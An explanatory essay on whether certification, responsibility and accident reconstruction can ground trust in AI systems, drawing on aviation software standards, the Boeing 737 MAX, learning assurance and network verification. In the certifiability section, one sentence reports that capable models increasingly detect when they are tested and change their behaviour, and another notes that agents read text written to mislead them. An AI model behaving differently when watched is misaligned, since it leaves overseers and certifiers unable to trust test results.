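# Certification, responsibility and the reconstruction of failures as grounds for trusting AI systems

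## Three grounds for trusting a computer system that few can check

High-assurance computing is the practice of building computer systems whose failure could kill or ruin people, and of gathering strong evidence before use that they will behave as specified. Such systems include flight-control software, railway signalling and radiotherapy machines. Almost nobody who depends on these systems can examine them. An aircraft passenger cannot read the code that moves the control surfaces, and would learn little from trying. The passenger has three indirect grounds for trusting the system: an authorised body has examined and certified it, some person or company must answer for it, and if it fails, investigators can usually work out why.

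Engineers and regulators developed these arrangements for software that people wrote line by line. Companies and public bodies now hand serious decisions to neural networks, automated vehicles and language-model agents, whose developers did not write out their behaviour in this way. Whether the arrangements still give good reason for trust depends partly on what trust is.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

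Philosophers treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Neither guarantees the other, since a person can trust a swindler or distrust an honest accountant. *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trusting as accepting vulnerability to another party and relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. Most philosophers therefore class trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier's influential test is how people can react when they are let down. Those who trusted may feel betrayed, while those who merely relied, as on an alarm clock that fails to ring, can only be disappointed.

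By that test, a machine may be the wrong sort of thing to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists five components of trust between people: confidence, a belief in the other's competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other acts from goodwill or a sense of commitment. AI systems can meet the first three conditions. But they have no feelings and cannot answer for their actions, so on Ryan's view they cannot meet the last two, and people can only rely on them. Ryan was arguing against an expert group of the European Commission, which had proposed that people should trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. One practical worry is that calling a product trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting its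 designers or users.

The philosophers Simion and Kelp disagree. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that an artefact can have obligations, which come from its functions. On their account, as *Beyond the algorithm* describes it, a function can come from what the designer intended the artefact to do or from what the artefact has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill strengthens trustworthiness on this view but is not necessary for it.

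Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Ryan would call dependence on a well-tested system reliance, and Simion and Kelp would call it trust, but both sides would want to know whether it rests on good grounds. The disagreement matters more after a failure. A machine cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence, so even someone who calls machines trustworthy needs a person or a firm to be answerable for them.

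In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define warranted trust in a way that can be tested. They argue that all trust in an AI model is trust that it will keep some "contract", meaning a stated piece of behaviour such as accuracy on a certain kind of case. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. One can check this by making the model better or worse and seeing whether the user's trust changes. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look polished. If a worse model were put behind the same screens, the doctor would trust it just as much, so the trust was unwarranted even if the original tool was good.

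Under this definition, people who cannot inspect a system themselves can still trust it by proxy, through experts, provided that the experts would have reached a different verdict on a bad system. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. Only a system capable of keeping the contract must be able to pass that scheme. A track record alone is a weaker basis for trust. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust naive when it rests solely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. When failures are rare and catastrophic, some years without one may show very little.

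### Certification, responsibility and reconstruction

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body, made before a system is used, that the system meets stated requirements. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), it arose in finance, healthcare and food safety because outsiders could not easily verify reliability for themselves. The economic case for certification is that when buyers cannot observe quality before they buy, sellers gain little by providing it, and quality can decline across the market. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, applied this reasoning to software and concluded that customers without the time or expertise to examine the evidence need an independent third party to do it.

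The committee regarded software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. The developer meets this burden with an assurance case (the committee called it a "dependability case"), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Use and environment matter because the property people care about usually lies outside the computer. A patient cares about the dose of radiation, but the software's specification describes signals at its ports, so the case has to connect the two. According to the National Research Council, only a tiny proportion of failures come from code that departs from its specification. Far more come from mistakes about what the system ought to do, and many others from poor design for its human users, so a certifier who only compared code with specification would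 miss most of these problems.

Responsibility means that somebody has duties in designing, operating and maintaining the system and must answer for neglecting them. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm, is the part that courts enforce. The National Research Council committee wanted every certificate to state who is accountable if the software falls short. It noted that accountability depends heavily on certification, because nobody can determine what counts as a failure without an explicit claim about what the software will do. The committee also thought that software should not be called dependable if its maker disclaims all remedies for such failures.

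Reconstruction is the work of establishing what happened in a failure, in what order and why. At least one country has had a national agency for this work in aviation since 1915. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the purpose is to prevent the next accident, and illustrates the work with a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot wanders about the flat instead of calling for help. The robot's data recorder shows that it had been losing its connection to the sensors in her home over the previous day. It had announced the problem aloud several times to Rose, who most likely did not understand it. A cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors as well. The investigators recommend a backup connection over the mobile network, fault alerts that go to an engineer, and a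 different way of cleaning the robot. Without a recorder and an independent team, Rose's family would have depended on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn any of this.

In civil aviation the three mechanisms support one another. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, attribute the safety of airliners to tough certification and robust, publicly visible investigation as well as good design. Certifiers write requirements to guard against known failures, many of which they learned about from past investigations. The requirements set out each party's responsibilities, including which tests the manufacturer must run and which inspections the airline must carry out. These responsibilities also include keeping evidence, and investigators use the resulting design records, maintenance logs and flight recorders after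 the next crash.

This arrangement can also fail when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work, a danger that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) illustrates with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Managers had often overruled technical experts who raised concerns, to keep to the manufacturer's timetable. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. The findings from the crashes did correct the standard, but only after the people on board had died. By the intervention test, trust based on the original certificate was unwarranted to the extent that commercial pressure would have produced the certificate whether or not the aircraft was safe.

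### How neural networks and agents differ from written code

A conventional program is a list of instructions. A hospital program might contain a line that marks a patient as urgent if blood oxygen falls below 92 per cent. When the program marks the wrong patients, an engineer can find that line and ask who chose the figure and on what evidence.

A neural network is a large arrangement of very simple calculations. Each unit takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

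$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $y$ passes through further layers of units, and the last layer produces an answer. Programmers write the code for the network but do not choose the weights $w$ or the offset $b$. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's answers with the correct ones on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Large networks have billions of weights. The treatment of any one patient depends on many of them at once, so the engineer cannot find a line of code that contains the figure 92 per cent.

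In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka wrote that engineers largely regarded learning systems as impossible to verify for safety-critical use, because verification assumes that a system's behaviour will not change, whereas learning changes it, and because the network is a black box. The first reason is weaker than it seems, since developers can freeze the weights after training and commonly do, but the network remains opaque.

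Language models are networks that produce text piece by piece. They usually choose each piece partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a growing literature on the resulting problem that nobody can assure such a system in the pass-or-fail terms of classical safety engineering. Chance alone need not prevent assurance, since engineers have long stated hardware reliability as a probability. It is harder to say which situations a probability for a language model covers, because users can type anything.

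An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code environment or accounts. Typically, a language model reads the task and writes an action, ordinary software performs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next action. An early misreading can therefore affect every later step. The word used to cover much more. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, counted as an agent anything that acts on a goal and has at least one capability from a list that included planning, learning and perception.

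### The decision chain

Harm seldom comes from a model alone. A decision chain is the sequence of human and machine steps, from design to final action, that produces an outcome. Here is an invented example of a decision chain.

A developer trains a neural network on records of past emergency visits to give each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The network can't run with missing values, so the integrator, the firm that connects it to a hospital's record system, writes code that replaces a missing blood pressure with a normal one. The hospital is short of staff at night, so it rules that patients who score 4 or 5 go to the waiting room unless the nurse objects. One night a man comes in with early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nobody has measured his blood pressure yet, so the code fills in a normal one, and the network gives him a 4. The nurse,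 with eleven other people waiting, accepts the score, and two hours later the man collapses.

If the tool had a certificate, it may well have covered the developer's network as tested on complete records, which is not quite the system the hospital was running. The developer can point to the integrator's substituted value, the integrator to the hospital's rule, and the hospital to the nurse's right to object. If each has a fair point, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Under the but-for test, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A, so all four could count as causes. If the hospital's log kept the score but not the inputs, investigators may never find out about the blood pressure.

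They would also have several audiences. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report a working group's conclusion that something is an explanation only for a particular group of people. For example, a message log that lets an engineer work out why a navigation system left the motorway is useless to the driver. The nurse in the example wants to know whether to overrule the next score. The man's family want to know why he waited, and the hospital's insurer wants to know whose mistake it was.

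### The transfer argument

The case for doubting that the three mechanisms will serve for AI as they have served for aircraft has three premises.

1. In conventional high-assurance systems, certification, responsibility and reconstruction together warrant trust.
2. Each mechanism depends on certain features of the system or of its records.
3. AI decision chains may lack some of those features.

So if a chain lacks a feature, the mechanism that depends on it gives no grounds for trust unless something else can serve the same purpose. This applies to each mechanism separately. In the triage case, a court might have good reason to hold the integrator liable even if the certificate gave very little reason for trust.

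The claim about conventional systems is weaker than it looks. The National Research Council committee found that certification regimes had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. It suspected that avionics software owed its excellent record largely to the industry's safety culture. A fair comparison has to measure AI against certification as people actually practise it.

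Certification seems to need requirements definite enough to check, evidence that reaches beyond the cases tested, and a system that does not change after it is examined. Reconstruction needs records and a way to work out the reason for a failure from them. On a standard philosophical account, responsibility requires that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences. Sander Beckers set out this account at a 2024 seminar, which Belle, Chockler and colleagues documented in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*.

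One can object that such lists are too demanding, since medical boards license surgeons and hospitals investigate their mistakes without anyone examining a surgeon's neurons. But colleagues can question a surgeon and know from their own training what a competent one would have done, and the board can revoke the licence. Anyone who thinks an opaque network should be treated the same way has to say what would replace those checks.

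Whether AI chains lack the features is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by system. A small network with frozen weights, a narrow task and complete logs may lack few of them, while an agent working across several companies' services may lack many. Some of the gaps have little to do with neural networks. If the triage log left out the patient's inputs, for example, that was because of someone's decision about what to store.

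## What a certificate establishes

Aviation authorities have certified aircraft software against a shared standard since the 1980s, and the software's safety record is excellent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its counterparts abroad approve software only as part of a specific product. Manufacturers usually show that their software is fit to fly by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011, but they may propose another method.

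### Failure conditions and software levels

The process starts with the aircraft as a whole. Safety engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure condition by its effects. A catastrophic condition usually means deaths and the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one may seriously or fatally injure some passengers, or leave the crew much less able to fly the aircraft. A major one significantly cuts the safety margin or adds to the crew's workload, and a minor one might mean a routine change of flight plan.

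The US regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A hazardous condition must be "extremely remote", and a major one must be "remote".

Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure by starting with a limit of one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, then dividing it equally among the roughly 100 failure conditions that could kill people on a large aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach the same figure from the requirement that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur in the whole working life of an aircraft type, which for a modern type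 means 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

A software's level, from A to E, depends on the worst effect a fault in it could have, and determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is something the developer must show, such as that the requirements are accurate and consistent. Rapita Systems, a software-verification company, publishes the totals below.

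| Level | Worst effect of faulty software | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

DO-178C does not cover the choice of level, which engineers make in a separate safety assessment, or the writing of the system requirements that the software has to meet. *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), concludes that the standard places "foundational reliance" on both. If the engineers put dangerous software at level D, its developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. Developers who follow the standard may also correctly implement bad requirements.

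### Tracing, independence and coverage

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown and help the aircraft stop. Under a hypothetical rule, they may rise only if the throttles are at idle and the left or right main wheels are carrying weight.

At the higher levels, the developer links this requirement to more detailed ones, then to the lines of code that carry them out, the tests of those lines and the test results. Someone can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, or up to find code that serves no requirement. In the triage example, the line that replaced a missing blood pressure with a normal one would have needed a requirement behind it, which somebody would have had to defend.

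For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work, because an author who misread a requirement while writing the code may misread it again while testing. Rapita Systems counts 33 such objectives at level A and 5 at level D, although other published counts are a few lower. The checker can work for the same company as the author.

Tests come from the requirements, and engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Let A mean that the left wheels carry weight, B that the right wheels do, and C that the throttles are at idle. The code must then compute "(A or B) and C". At level C, one test that reaches this line is enough. Level B needs at least two, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the answer on its own. Four tests achieve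 this:

| Test | A | B | C | (A or B) and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the answer changes. The same holds for B in tests 2 and 3, and for C in tests 1 and 4. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can be enough.

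Suppose the programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and C". The faulty code passes tests 1 and 4, which are enough to satisfy the level B rule, but fails test 3. Now suppose the programmer instead wrote an "or" that is true only when exactly one side carries weight. This code passes all four tests, though the spoilers would stay down whenever both sets of wheels were on the runway. A test of an ordinary landing, taken from the requirement, would catch this mistake. Coverage is therefore useful mainly as a check on tests that engineers have already derived from the requirements, and it cannot reveal that a requirement itself was wrong.

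### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose engineers run a system for $t$ hours in realistic conditions and see no failures. If the system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

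$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

To bring this bound down to $10^{-9}$ per hour, $t$ must be about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot feasibly show that software meets a stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still expect to wait 114 years.

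Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together if their failures are independent. But different programmers can make the same mistake, and showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

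Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who knows only that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing should give it about even odds of surviving another $t$ hours. This follows, for example, if the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The chance of surviving a further $s$ hours is then $t/(t+s)$, which is one half when $s = t$. So it takes about a billion hours of failure-free testing to justify even odds on another billion hours without failure.

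These results apply to very low failure rates in systems that run continuously. By the $3/t$ rule, a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours needs only 30,000 hours without a failure, or about two months on 20 machines. Butler and Finelli found that testing could also be feasible for a system that receives an input only once a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Testing to their stricter target would then take about 16 days, but a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs every second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a figure, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

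### What the certificate rests on

Certifiers know more than Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew only the system's test record, because they can also examine how the developer worked and why the design should be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way of combining such knowledge with testing. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, then after $n$ hours without failure the system is likely to run for another $10n$ hours without one.

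The developer can justify the billion hours in stages. A new type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which on this reasoning needs only 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's flying then helps to justify the second, when more aircraft are in service. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects that this exposes early users to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the early risk is still low enough to be tolerable. The method also assumes that future use will resemble past use, so a software update or a new operating environment weakens the inference. When incidents occur, the airline has to report them and the manufacturer has to correct the fault.

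The certificate for highly critical software therefore rests on three things besides tests: a disciplined process, an understanding of the design, and past service. The weak point is the initial 95 per cent, which is a judgement. DO-178C contains no calculation that turns 71 completed objectives into a probability that the software is free of faults. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument implicit in the standard and found that the standard gave no reason for most of its objectives. The committee that wrote it had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on the reasons.

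The best evidence that the process works is the safety record of airliners. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reports that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, although some incidents came from faulty requirements. He adds that "we do not really know why" the practices are effective. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, doubt that anyone has established whether such standards work at all. The National Research Council's suspicion that the industry's safety culture explains much of the record is also consistent with these facts. Without knowing which practices matter, it is hard to say which ones could safely be dropped for a new kind of software, such as a system that learns from data.

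### Assurance cases

The assurance case, which the National Research Council committee wanted every developer to produce, is meant to supply the missing reasons. Its argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence.

For the spoilers, the top claim might be that they will not rise in flight. The argument could be that they rise only on the computer's command, that the computer gives the command only when a wheel sensor reports weight, and that the sensors do not report weight in the air. The evidence would include the wiring analysis for the first of these smaller claims, code reviews and test results for the second, and the sensors' failure records for the third. Writing the argument down lets a critic attack a specific claim. If ice can jam a sensor in the "weight" position, the third claim is false and the argument fails even if the code is good.

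Critics say this format invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. The developer has a commercial interest in concluding that the system is safe, starts from that conclusion, and then collects support for it. Reviewers receive a long, one-sided argument. Rushby, who takes the problem seriously, warns that people may be unable to assess such large arguments reliably. He worries most that a case written for one product may have no outside readers except the regulator.

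He suggests that many reviewers with different points of view search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, much as safety engineers search for hazards. He would also have developers build most cases from templates that the whole industry has scrutinised, so that each regulator does not have to judge a new argument alone. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence laboratory, says that a case also needs negative evidence, from attempts to make the system misbehave; developers who find none probably haven't looked hard enough.

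This is a fair answer to the criticism of the format, since a checklist such as DO-178C also has assumptions, and these are harder to challenge because nobody has written them down. It is less convincing as an account of practice, because a search for defeaters works only if the people doing it have the time and independence to find one, and a company close to a delivery date may not want them to find one.

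### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed it too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

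The MCAS software behaved as its requirements specified. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among system failures, in which harm comes from the way parts interact even though all or most of them meet their requirements. More testing of the code against its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

The crucial mistake was about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had expected them to recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a familiar kind of stabiliser fault and correct it. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these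 warnings. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to cope. A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could cause it, under the rule against single failures. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions therefore allowed the single-sensor design before anyone tested the finished system.

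The FAA was poorly placed to notice. US law allows it to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and it delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. These employees could meet a rule that the checker must not be the author, but they and the author both worked for Boeing.

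The FAA grounded the fleet in 2019 and let it fly again in late 2020, after Boeing changed the design. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must also train for the problem in a simulator.

The wider rules changed more slowly. The 2020 Act that limited self-certification also required the FAA to make manufacturers' assumptions easier to see. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) does this by emphasising that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. In the same month, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing systems on large airliners, including flight controls. The guidance on documentation is voluntary, because manufacturers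 may show compliance in other ways. But if a manufacturer documents a response time, a reviewer can test it by timing crews in a simulator with every alarm the failure would set off.

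## Whether systems that learn from data can be certified

A system is certifiable if it has the properties that would justify an authorised body in finding that it meets its requirements. Aircraft practice suggests five: its specification can be checked, each of its parts can be traced to a requirement, it behaves predictably even in untested cases, its operating environment has known limits, and it does not change after the certifier examines it unless it is examined again.

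This section uses two invented systems to examine how far learned software has these properties. The first is an image classifier on a small aircraft that uses camera images to report whether the runway is clear or obstructed during the approach to land. Its developer froze its weights after training. The second is a language-model agent that rearranges a hospital's appointments. It reads patients' messages, changes the calendar, searches the web and sends replies.

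### The five conditions

Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes a picture show an obstructed runway, which is why the developer trains a classifier. The developer can still write a statistical specification, for instance that the classifier must miss no more than one obstruction in 10,000 in daylight, and test the classifier on pictures that people have labelled. The hospital agent's task is harder to specify. Two good receptionists might disagree about whether to move one patient's scan to make room for another's, and staff will soon ask the agent to do things nobody had in mind when the hospital bought it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a hazard analysis of a general-purpose system would have to cover every function people might ask of it and every setting they might use it in.

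Neither system has traceability in the old sense, because no weight implements a single requirement. The nearest substitute is to trace requirements to data. Developers can trace the requirement that the classifier work in snow to the training pictures of snow and to the tests on other pictures of snow. A hospital can't do this with a language model that another company trained on an enormous amount of text.

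The classifier seems more predictable than its reputation suggests, because its parameters no longer change and the same input always gives the same output. Flaherty notes in *Getting to trust AI* that the FAA calls such a component machine-learned, as opposed to machine learning. But a certifier also needs to infer from tested inputs how the system will handle untested ones, and a small change in a picture can change a network's answer completely. Researchers showed this on traffic-sign recognition in top-selling cars. Cheap printed stickers with swirling coloured patterns could hide real signs from the software or make it report signs that were not there.

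Hardware can also make a system's behavior less repeatable. Flaherty describes a graphics processor with 650 kilobytes of built-in code that its maker treats as a trade secret. He also says two chips sold as the same product may differ in timing. The usual advice to aircraft developers is to use chips whose logic they can configure and document themselves.

The agent's behaviour is even less predictable, because it chooses its words partly by chance and each reply it receives affects its next step. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* adds that the most capable models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. When they do, a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

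A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the classifier, this might be daylight, no fog and a list of forty airports. The aircraft needs a reliable way to detect when it has left that domain. The agent reads whatever it receives from patients and websites, including text written to mislead it.

The classifier is stable because its weights are frozen, although its surroundings may still change, for example when an airport repaints its runway. The agent can change without the hospital doing anything, since the model's supplier may replace the model and other firms may alter the tools the agent uses. The classifier comes close to meeting three of the conditions and has partial substitutes for the other two, while the agent, as described, meets none.

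### Why code coverage says so little

One could try to certify the classifier under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, as if it were ordinary code. It would pass the coverage requirement almost at once. The program that runs a trained network, known as the inference code, consists mainly of loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. A typical unit then applies the rule

$$f(z) = \max(0, z)$$

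which gives the sum $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The only interesting decision in the code is whether $z$ is greater than zero. One picture makes the program take this decision thousands of times, with both outcomes. It also runs every statement in the loops. Since the decision contains a single condition, the same picture even satisfies the level A rule that each condition must be shown to affect the outcome.

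If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the classifier would become useless, but its code and test coverage would stay the same. The tests show that the program multiplies and adds correctly, which matters, but the behaviour that could kill someone depends on the weights.

In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising this share did not make tests better at finding faults and could make them worse. This is probably because a unit has no requirement of its own. An engineer may recognise a mistake in an untested line of code, but cannot tell from the activation of one more unit whether the network's answer was right.

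### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed alternative. Its approach, learning assurance, applies the discipline of DO-178C to the data and training as well as the code. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance turns this into a W. As Flaherty describes it, developers check that they have enough data, and that the data are of good quality and represent the conditions of use. They verify the training process, then test the trained model on data it has not seen. Next, they convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer, which has limited memory, and show that the software keeps the model's properties. Finally, they confirm that they kept the training and test data independent and that the system meets its requirements.

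The central technical question is generalisation, meaning how well performance on the test pictures predicts performance on new ones. Suppose a developer tests the classifier on $n$ pictures drawn at random from the conditions of use. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, gives this bound with 95 per cent confidence:

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{test error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

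With 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion pictures. If the classifier made no mistakes on the test pictures, about 3 million would be enough by the $3/t$ bound. Both calculations assume that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. If deer stand on runways mostly at dusk and the developer collected pictures mostly at noon, the bound applies to the error rate on pictures like the developer's, which may differ from the error rate in use.

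Learning assurance depends on a judgement that the data are complete enough, and nobody can count the situations missing from a data set. EASA (2026) has funded research, called MLEAP, on this problem and on how to measure generalisation and robustness. It also accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. The process can therefore support a claim about average performance in stated conditions, but it gives certifiers little of the understanding of the design that they rely on with conventional software.

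EASA reduces the burden by asking for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. Its AI levels run from 0, where the system only processes information, to 3, where it acts with little or no human involvement during operation. A runway classifier that warns a pilot is at level 1 because the pilot decides what to do. This makes approval easier to justify, provided the pilot keeps looking at the runway.

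Most of this framework is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends the proposal to respond to the EU's AI Act and to make it easier to use AI in other parts of aviation later. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026, EASA issued a draft of its third and last planned concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Both documents were still proposals when EASA described them to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion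 at a meeting that month.

The industry has worked on its own counterpart to DO-178C. In 2019, SAE, an engineering-standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. The group limited the first version to models that developers train before use and then freeze, which suits the runway classifier but excludes systems that keep learning in flight.

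Two documents serve a similar purpose for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the whole life of an AI system in a road vehicle, including how developers specify and collect data and argue that the result is safe. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous product to provide a safety case, an assurance case about safety, and lists topics the case must address. It does not set a pass mark for performance.

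UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, part of the safety case is probably wrong. An indicator like this can expose a bad assumption before anyone is hurt, which a one-time certificate cannot do, but only if the developer thought to write that assumption down.

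### Proving things about small networks

Some networks can be checked by mathematical proof instead of testing. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

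In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. They used it to prove that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. The proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, including those that nobody would have tested.

The proof is possible because each unit applies the $\max(0,z)$ rule. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can check whether those equations allow a violation. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by starting with the equations and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It proved many of the properties the researchers wanted, and for one property it found an input that violated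 it, which is as useful to an engineer as a proof.

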